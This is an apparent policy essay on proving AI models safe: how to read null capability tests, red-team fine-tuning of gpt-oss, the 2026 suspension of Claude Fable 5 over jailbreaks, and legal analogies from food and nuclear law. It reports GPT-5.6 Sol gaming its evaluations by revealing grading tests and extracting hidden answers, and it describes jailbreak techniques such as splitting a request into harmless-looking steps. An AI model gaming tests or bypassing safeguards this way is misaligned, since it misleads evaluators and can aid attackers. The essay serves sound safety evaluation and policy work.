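If 30 of 100 models similar to the one being tested have the capability, a test that finds it 80 percent of the time catches 24 of them and misses 6. The other 70 lack the capability and also give null results, which makes 76 in total. A model with a null result therefore has about an 8 percent chance of having the capability (6 out of 76). If the test finds the capability only 40 percent of the time, it misses 18 models, and the chance rises to about 20 percent (18 out of 88).

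If the probability that a model has a capability is *r* before a test, and a model with the capability passes with probability *d*, then the probability that the model has the capability after failing is *r*(1 − *d*) / [*r*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *r*]. This assumes that a model without the capability never passes.

Neither null result would meet a legal standard of 95 percent confidence that the capability is absent. If the initial probability that the model has the capability is 30 percent, a developer would need a test that detects it at least 88 percent of the time when it is present. If the law required only that the capability be more likely absent than present, the developer would meet the standard without testing.

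The starting probability matters just as much. A null result on the 80 percent test lowers the probability that an old, weak model has the capability from 5 percent to about 1 percent. For a frontier model, it lowers the probability from 60 percent to 23 percent. The same result can therefore be good grounds for releasing one model but poor grounds for releasing another.

Both numbers are hard to estimate. Developers can base the starting probability on the results of similar models and experts' forecasts. They can estimate how often a test finds a capability by trying it on models known to have it, though no such model may exist when the capability is new. Two honest experts could easily disagree about whether the test finds the capability 80 percent or 40 percent of the time. But if they write their numbers down, a regulator can at least see that they disagree about the quality of the test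 and not about the model.

Repeating the test helps greatly if each repetition misses for its own reasons, but very little if they all miss for the same reason. Suppose again that a test has a 20 percent chance of missing the capability, but that 15 of those 20 percentage points come from a cause that would defeat every test of this kind, perhaps because all of them lack a software tool that the model needs. The table gives the probability that the model has the capability after one, two and three null results, starting from 30 percent.

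| Null results | Tests miss independently | Tests share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 6.0% |

With the shared blind spot, the probability stays at about 6 percent however often the developer repeats the test. Butler and Finelli criticized a similar assumption in software engineering. Some engineers hoped to make software very reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, so that if one version failed, another could still give the right result. This works only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could show this by experiment at the level of reliability required.

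AI companies' tests probably also share blind spots, because the companies use many of the same benchmarks and learn from the same published research. After several automated tests have found nothing, a developer would usually learn more from a different kind of test, such as a trial with human participants, than from another automated one. Similarly, when a court compares one company's tests with its rivals', null results from five companies that used the same method provide much less than five times the evidence of one.

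### Weak elicitation

Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, fails most simply when the model refuses to answer. In August 2025, OpenAI researchers tested their company's open-weight model gpt-oss on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The released model scored zero because it refused. The researchers then trained a copy of the model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. After some further training in biology, the copy scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20 percent.

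The zero said nothing about what the model knew, so developers need to test a version without refusal training.

A model can also fail because the testers stop too early or give it poor instructions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every attempt at a simulated attack on a company network, and that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) noted it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Testers should therefore report the budget behind a null result. Others can check and extend a finding that the model failed within a day and $500 of computing, but a claim that the model cannot do the task goes beyond what the testers observed.

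Some models make the measurement harder by cheating. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR found that the model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. It also thought the wording of the testers' prompts could affect how often a model cheats.

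Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. If the test is meant to measure hacking ability, breaking into the test is itself some evidence of that ability, and testers who report only a low score would be leaving out the most relevant thing they saw.

Models may also perform differently when they recognize that they are being tested.

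### Fine-tuning and tools added after release

Wallace and colleagues also tested how dangerous an attacker with access to gpt-oss's weights could make the model. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and perhaps several million dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the larger version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could, using the methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

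For biology, they trained the model to search the web and answer specialist questions, and gave it practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The modified model scored one point better than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's internal tests and worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Even after practice, the modified model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

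For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept professional-level ones for the final test. Its score on that test rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. None of the other methods they tried, such as letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps, improved results by more than four percentage points. On five simulated networks, neither the modified model nor o3 succeeded without hints.

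OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even this training did not bring the model to the High threshold in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI released the weights.

This is much better evidence than a test of the model as released. At least for a model this far from the threshold, it also answers Howard's argument that no developer could show an open-weight model to be safe. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but its training methods were better than almost any attacker's, and it described its procedure in enough detail for others to criticize.

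Wallace and colleagues described several ways they might have underestimated the model. Their training sets were small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, although other researchers had already improved results by having a model delegate parts of an attack to other agents. An attacker could also train the model on the documents on dangerous subjects that OpenAI had removed from its training data, much as in CalChamber's example of a third party who adds weapons data.

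OpenAI roughly halved the amount of certain biological data used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had the full amount. This gives some indirect evidence that adding biological data back might not help an attacker much. But the comparison concerned biology in general, and the few documents that OpenAI filtered out as hazardous could have a disproportionate effect.

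The way the model failed at hacking is also a reason for caution. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. These are weaknesses in carrying out a long task rather than gaps in its knowledge of hacking, and better software around the model or a human attacker working with it might correct some of them.

Repeated attempts could also help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge for the model to solve 75 percent of the professional-level challenges at least once. They thought that many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. The same success rate is therefore more dangerous in some kinds of attack than in others.

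The null result on the simulated networks was the least informative part of the study. When every model fails a test, the scores can't distinguish a model that is close to succeeding from one that is far from it. Because o3 also scored zero without hints, comparing the two models on that test didn't show which was more dangerous.

Open-weight models have improved a lot since then. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July 2026, AISI estimated they were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the agencies testing this Chinese model judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had initial access. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs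 comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a successor matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three harder networks.

None of this refutes OpenAI's finding about gpt-oss, because these are different models. But Wallace and colleagues also judged the release by how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download. This argument gets easier to make with every release, since it works for any model that is only slightly better than the last. They warned that a series of such releases could reach a dangerous level without any single one adding much, and recommended considering absolute risk as well.

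### Proxy tasks unlike real use

A model's failure at proxy tasks is evidence that it lacks a capability only if the tasks and test conditions represent real use, as Goemans and colleagues pointed out in their template for inability arguments.

A failed test is more convincing evidence that a model lacks a capability if the test is easier than real use. If the test is harder, or closes off routes that a real attacker could take, the model might fail it and still be dangerous. Tests that are too easy are a problem for showing that a capability is present, because a model might pass them without being able to do the real task.

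Hacking tests are often criticized as too easy. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on AISI's simulated networks, or cyber ranges, Ghanem (2025) criticized capture-the-flag challenges as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders who watch for intruders. AISI has also acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, adds that many benchmarks use flaws that are already documented or targets built for the test.

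These shortcomings weaken the claim that a model which passes the test could attack a real company. But they make a failure stronger evidence that a model couldn't, since one that can't break into an undefended practice network would probably do no better with a security team watching.

Other features of the same tests make a failure less informative. According to Thesis9, AISI's hardest range had no cloud systems, real users or internet access. A real attacker could send an employee a deceptive email or look up the manual for an unfamiliar device. The model also had to work alone, whereas a human attacker could take over whenever it got stuck. A failure is therefore evidence that the model can't carry out the attack by itself from inside the network, but much weaker evidence that it can't help a person carry it out.

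GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, never broke into AISI's hardest range. Irregular also tested it on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that require finding and exploiting flaws in current, off-the-shelf systems that nobody has weakened for the purpose. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 34 of 226. A developer could truthfully have reported that the model failed every attempt to break into a hardened company network, even though it could find and exploit flaws in real software. The FrontierCyber result would have been more relevant to the water utility's software flaw described earlier.

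Biology has a similar problem because most of its tests are written questions. Wallace and colleagues tried to get closer to practical work with a benchmark based on protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and were not available online. Twelve experts with doctorates answered some of the same questions as a baseline. But even a question about what went wrong in an experiment measures only what a model can write, and a person still has to do the laboratory work. A test can also be too hard if it requires specialist answers when a novice mainly needs encouragement, a plan and help with simple mistakes.

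The choice of test can also determine the result. The modified gpt-oss exceeded the expert baseline on questions about creating biological threats but fell short of it on debugging protocols, so a company that ran only the protocol test would have had a null result. Irregular's and AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol differ in the same way. Testers should therefore choose their tasks, and explain why each is necessary for the harm, before they see any scores.

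### How fast a result ages

AISI built its hardest range, Zero Energy, to last. It took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak route for the model to find, but AISI deliberately did not include one in Zero Energy.

On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had broken into the network without human help in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 11 successes out of 11 imply a success rate of at least 76 percent, with 95 percent confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol had not succeeded in any run. OpenAI released Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

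AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for this test, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use either model to break into a well-defended company. But a test of a hazardous capability is supposed to leave out the safeguards, and the models still had to find a route through the network that nobody had planted. According to Constantin, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

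AISI's staff, who know more about such tests than almost anyone, were surprised. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI had already raised its forecasts several times that year. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

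Such sudden changes can occur partly because a modest improvement at each step of a task can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model has to get every one right. If it completes each step 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole attack only about 3 percent of the time, and ten attempts would probably all fail. If it completes each step 99 percent of the time, it completes the attack about 72 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real models can recover from some mistakes.

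Testers will get little warning of this if they record only whether the model finished the attack. They can see it coming if they also count the steps the model completes, as AISI does in its 32-step range, or use many separate challenges of varying difficulty. On FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, far more than the 34 that GPT-5.6 Sol solved, but Sol's score already showed that it had much of the skill needed to attack a whole network.

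GPT-6 Astra's success does not change what AISI found about GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that may still be unable to break into Zero Energy. But any claim that no model can break into a hardened network is now out of date, as is any forecast that used Sol's failure to predict how long that would remain true. A developer that described its model in July as less capable than the frontier would also have to say which frontier it meant.

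The finding about Sol could also become outdated if someone connected Sol to better software, perhaps including tools that a stronger model wrote. Only a new test of Sol with those tools would show whether the finding still held. SB 1047 and SB 53 both set yearly reviews, but in 2026 a year was long enough for AISI's results to go from no model finishing its 32-step attack to two models finishing a much harder one every time.

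## Whether safeguards can be shown to hold: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

A developer that wants to release a model with a hazardous capability has to prove instead that nobody will get past the model's safeguards. In June 2026 a dispute over this took Anthropic's most capable model off the market for nineteen days.

### One model, two releases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with the same weights, on June 9. It made Fable 5 available to the general public with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. It gave Mythos 5, which lacked those safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend important software.

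The safeguards had to block access to strong hacking abilities. In one test in Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits in 88.4 percent of attempts, compared with 8.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, an older public model. Fable 5's main protection was a two-stage filter. A probe monitored the model's internal activity in every conversation, and a second AI model, called a classifier, checked the conversations the probe flagged. When the filter blocked a request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave hackers no more help than Opus 4.8, but this is true only when the filter works.

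A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behavior, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class, such as most kinds of hacking. Universal jailbreaks are more dangerous because an attacker can carry out every step of an attack without defeating the safeguards again. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a category of minor jailbreaks. The company deliberately blocks many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so a prompt that gets past the filter may still not unblock anything dangerous.

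Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", according to the system card, but never claimed that nobody could jailbreak the model. In a public competition, outsiders attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours and found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. However, they could not fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic's own automated attacker could do both. It completed 5 percent of a set of short hacking tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57 percent against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

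### The order of June 12

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

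Anthropic did not comply, and that evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the controls covered everyone outside the United States and every foreign national inside it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone that night.

The order was issued under export controls, not an AI safety statute, so Lutnick did not have to show that Fable 5 met a legal definition of hazardous capability, and Anthropic had no published standard to meet. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that export controls suit defined uses, such as developing a weapon, but are poorly suited to cutting off a whole class of people from a running service. Some export-control experts thought the government had no legal authority for the order, according to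 eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result a licensing regime with no agreed thresholds.

The administration and Anthropic were already in a dispute over military uses of Claude, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive. The motive matters for judging the officials, but it doesn't affect whether the safeguards worked.

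### What the bypass showed

Amazon's researchers had used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set". Officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. On this view, any way past the safeguards was serious because of the underlying model's capabilities. An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, a condition that had little to do with Fable 5's safeguards.

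Anthropic replied that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any company at present. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that withdrawing models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It also cited thousands of hours of testing in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak. *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by AI Village, a group that tests AI systems for weaknesses, accepted Lutnick's concern that determined attackers can get past guardrails, but argued that no government could consistently demand perfect resistance. Officials had published no standard, so Anthropic and AI Village were each arguing against their own reading of what the government wanted.

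Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read a copy of the research that Anthropic gave her. According to CyberScoop, she wrote that finding flaws, fixing them and testing the repairs is ordinary defensive work, and that getting Fable 5 to do it was not a bypass. More than 100 security leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, calling models of this class "quite good" at hacking but "not uniquely good".

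Moussouris's opinion is the better evidence because she had read the research. AI Village helped draft the letter but based its own statement on Anthropic's public description of the jailbreak. SC Media reports that Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, criticized some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat. Anthropic's own tests also seem inconsistent with the letter's claim. On a benchmark of browser exploits, Mythos 5 achieved 78 percent of the possible steps and GPT-5.5 achieved 34 percent.

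The comparison with weaker models shows that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere, but not whether the same method would have worked on a task that only Mythos 5 can do. Success at a task that a small model can do reveals very little about how much of a stronger model's ability a jailbreak has unblocked. Anthropic's most important claim was that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and the comparison alone could not establish that.

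### Better evidence for the government's concern

The strongest public evidence for the government's side was in the system card Anthropic published on the day of the release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the final version of the safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers developed a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking, including how to find and exploit flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack as an agent. They could not reliably get it to complete long attacks, but they were still working on the method when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

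Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic had hired, also exploited a Firefox flaw using Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. It needed five days to adapt its method to the final version.

AISI's result is compatible with Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because the company used that term only for methods that unblock most or all hacking tasks. The jailbreak was fairly broad, since it worked on several kinds of question, but shallow, since it failed on long tasks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, treats breadth and depth as separate measures. A reader told only that no universal jailbreak had been found could easily miss that a broad, shallow one had been.

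The AI Security Institute's tests of other models also give reason for doubt. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, although the expert effort required differed fortyfold between two models released six months apart. *Computer Weekly* reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models.

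Such progress can reverse when somebody invents a better attack. CNAS reports that by January 2026 testers had spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's defenses without finding a universal jailbreak. In February AISI developed a stronger attack method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Even if attack methods didn't change, 1,000 hours without a success would, by the rule of three, be consistent with about one success every 330 hours. People attacking a popular model could together spend 330 hours on it in a day.

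The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. It argues that if people can easily jailbreak Fable 5, the risk could be as large as risks that justify government action in other industries. AISI showed that experts could partly get through the safeguards in a few days, so officials had good reason to doubt that the safeguards would hold against a skilled and patient adversary such as a hostile state. This doesn't mean that ordinary criminals could easily get through. Amazon's report, which prompted officials to act, was much weaker evidence than AISI's tests that a skilled adversary could do so.

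### What ended the suspension

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations on June 26 and lifted the export controls on both versions on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. The old safeguards had not satisfied the secretary of commerce, but Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

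The 99 percent figure is for one known technique, so it is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem but almost no evidence about the share of other jailbreaks that the classifier would stop.

The new classifier also interrupted more harmless coding and debugging. Before the suspension, the safeguards had activated in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier stops 99 percent of malicious sessions and 4 percent of the others. In a million sessions, it would stop 99 malicious ones, miss one, and interrupt about 40,000 harmless ones. A developer can miss fewer malicious sessions by interrupting more harmless ones. If it blocked every request about software, it could come close to showing that nobody can use its model for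 hacking, but the model would be useless to programmers. Testing can measure this tradeoff, but somebody has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

Anthropic also promised to give government partners early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, so that the partners could test both before a broad release. It said it would tell officials about significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it built in response, and provide computing power for government testing. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed similar commitments, including coordination on future models.

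None of this showed that Fable 5's safeguards were impossible to bypass. In practice the government accepted a repair to one known weakness and a process for dealing with future ones. A developer can meet that requirement, but the government did not publish it as a standard. The Cato Institute complained that no one knew what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough.

The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before the government can suspend a model, with emergency orders expiring after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. This would put the burden of proof on the government. Amazon's report almost certainly would not have met that test. But the test would also prevent the government from acting on a proven universal jailbreak until somebody had used it, which could be too late.

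In September Anthropic changed what its safeguards block. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the new model lets all users look for flaws in source code but still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, a task more typical of attackers. Much of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do no longer counts as a jailbreak because Anthropic now permits it, so whether safeguards hold depends partly on what the developer chooses to forbid.

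### A severity scale for jailbreaks

By June 30 Anthropic and other companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft rates each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
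| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or stays confidential | It is already public |

The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is at level 0, whatever its other scores. Reviewers may not lower the level, but they may raise it if the total seems to understate the danger, for example when a narrow technique reveals a serious flaw in widely used software.

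If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's jailbreak would be at level 0. AISI's would score higher for breadth, but its level would depend on whether Fable 5's answers went beyond what other models could provide.

Capability gain raises the same problem as the phrase "significantly more difficult" in SB 1047, because it depends on what the attacker could do otherwise. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. That is sensible for one old flaw, but the baseline also includes rival AI models. A jailbreak that unblocks a given level of hacking skill will therefore fall in severity as rivals catch up, even though more people will then be able to do the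 damage. Wallace and colleagues worried about a similar effect with open-weight models.

Adding up the scores may also understate the danger from hostile states, the adversaries that worried officials most. A jailbreak that is hard to find and hard to use scores low on two of the four criteria, even if it gives an expert extraordinary help. Those obstacles would stop most criminals, but a hostile state can employ specialists for months. Reviewers can correct for this by raising the level.

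The scale still makes part of the dispute measurable. Once someone reports a jailbreak, others can try the same tasks on weaker models, count the kinds of attack it works on, and time how long a newcomer takes to use it. With it, officials and Anthropic could have argued in June about particular scores instead of whether the word "jailbreak" was alarming. CNAS proposes a similar scale, but CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce and rate each jailbreak, so that the score would not depend on the company whose model is affected.

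But evaluators can't score a jailbreak until someone finds it, so proving that no critical jailbreak exists is as hard as proving that no jailbreak exists at all.

The scale can also make a weaker claim sound like a stronger one. In June, Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September, it wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. Its example of a critical severity jailbreak was one that is universal and also easy to find and use. A universal jailbreak that only specialists could find might not qualify, so the September statement could be true even if testers had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

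Anthropic also reported that Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 in about 74 hours. But in four sessions the lab's testers obtained a working exploit by splitting the task into requests that looked harmless and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Fable 5.1's safeguards were meant to allow almost everything it contributed. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable 5.1. If this expectation is wrong, an attacker could get dangerous help from Fable 5.1 without a jailbreak, and the severity scale would not register it.

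A more useful claim might be about how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. Testers can check Anthropic's expectation that its classifiers would withstand several days of expert attack, provided the company specifies what counts as a success. Manufacturers already sell safes rated for how many minutes they resist skilled people with tools. But because anyone can copy a published jailbreak, while a burglar has to break into each safe separately, a developer that relied on such a rating would also have to show how quickly it can detect and block a new jailbreak.

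## How other safety laws have framed the same demand

Since the 1950s, long before SB 1047, laws have required companies such as food manufacturers and nuclear operators to show that harm will not occur. Courts have repeatedly had to decide how much certainty these laws demand, and they have nearly always required less than complete certainty. The laws differ on which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

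### Food additives and the Delaney Clause

In the United States, a company generally cannot use a new food additive until the government issues a regulation permitting it. The company has the burden of proof, because officials may not issue the regulation if the data fail to establish that the additive will be safe. In the Code of Federal Regulations, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines "safe" to mean that competent scientists have "a reasonable certainty" that the substance is not harmful under the conditions of its intended use. The same rule acknowledges that nobody can establish "the absolute harmlessness of the use of any substance" with complete certainty. The FDA thus accepts the point SB 1047's opponents made about proving a negative, but it still approves additives that meet the standard of reasonable certainty.

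Congress made an exception for cancer in 1958. Representative James Delaney was alarmed that the FDA had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Scientists testified that they could not determine a safe dose of any carcinogen, so Congress adopted the Delaney Clause, under which no additive counts as safe if it is "found to induce cancer" in people or animals, however small the dose.

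The Delaney Clause, the usual example of a zero-risk law, never required a company to prove that its additive could not cause cancer. It banned an additive only after someone had found that it did. An additive with a null result in an appropriate test could go on the market once it met the ordinary standard of reasonable certainty. By contrast, SB 1047's February draft attached fairly mild consequences to a hazardous capability, but to avoid them a developer had to exclude the possibility that its model had one.

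The Delaney Clause became stricter over the years although Congress did not change its wording. Chemists in the 1950s typically measured residues in parts per million, and later chemists could find parts per billion or less. Laboratories also tested more substances on animals and found more carcinogens. A law that attaches a fixed consequence to any trace of a hazardous capability would likewise become stricter as testers got better at eliciting capabilities.

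The test case involved four pesticides: benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had permitted their residues in processed foods such as raisins and peppermint oil when there was no evidence that they caused cancer. In 1988 the EPA found that all four did, but it kept the permissions because it considered the risk negligible. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit overturned that decision, holding that officials had no discretion once they had found that a substance caused cancer.

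The EPA had cited a National Academy of Sciences study suggesting that the clause could ban some pesticides while allowing riskier ones. This could happen because the clause applied only to pesticides that became more concentrated during processing. The judges did not defend this result, but thought only Congress could change it. Another federal court had already refused to make an exception for a dye whose lifetime cancer risk the FDA had estimated at one in 19 billion at most. Pesticide manufacturers went to the Supreme Court, which let the Ninth Circuit's ruling stand. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*, they argued that consumers would lose more than they gained from a ban on pesticides with a one-in-a-million risk.

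Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause in 1996. The EPA must now find "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure, and it has generally treated a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million as low enough. It must also add a tenfold margin of safety for children unless reliable data support a different one. The standard's wording is no more precise than SB 1047's, but the EPA uses numbers to apply it.

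The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA used the version for food colorings to withdraw its approval of Red No. 3. The dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal process that the agency said does not occur in people.

### Nuclear power and "adequate protection"

The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ensure that nuclear plants provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". A company applying for a license must show that its plant meets this standard. Congress did not define "adequate" and left the commission to work out which precautions the standard requires.

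In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit said that adequate protection "almost certainly will not" mean zero risk, but that the commission may not consider cost when deciding what is adequate, or excuse a plant that cannot afford it. The commission may also order improvements beyond that level, and may weigh cost only for those. The court agreed with the commission's predecessor that a plant is no safer because people need its electricity. Reasonable care, by contrast, weighs the cost of every precaution. Under a nuclear-style rule, a developer could not defend a dangerous model by pointing to the software flaws the model had helped to repair.

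Nuclear law also suggests an answer to the complaint that developers cannot judge a model before it exists. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld a permit to build a reactor, which three unions had challenged because the regulator had not yet found that the reactor would be safe to operate. The Court held that the regulator had to make a definitive finding only before operation. Until then, the company was building at its own risk and might never get a license. A state could likewise let a developer train a model and require a finding before release. The comparison is imperfect because a reactor without fuel can't melt down, whereas a thief can steal a finished model before anyone has tested it.

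The phrase "reasonable assurance" in SB 1047's June draft had also been used earlier in nuclear licensing. In *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975), opponents of the Maine Yankee plant challenged its license in the D.C. Circuit. The court held that the evidence gave reasonable assurance that the small amount of added radiation would not endanger the public, and that the evidence was not inadequate merely because it "did not look beyond present technology". A court that read SB 1047 the same way would have accepted a null result obtained with the best methods available at the time.

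But plants run for decades, and the NRC can order an operator to modify a plant it has already licensed, which it calls backfitting. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission complained that the existing backfitting rule had not made the NRC systematically review older plants. Other government bodies complained that the same rule had let the NRC impose expensive changes indiscriminately.

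In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried to satisfy both groups with a new rule, which the D.C. Circuit threw out in 1987. The judges called the rule "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness" and suspected that the NRC had made it vague on purpose. It could have let the NRC consider cost when defining adequate protection. The NRC says its replacement rule clearly excludes cost from that definition. The D.C. Circuit upheld the replacement in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

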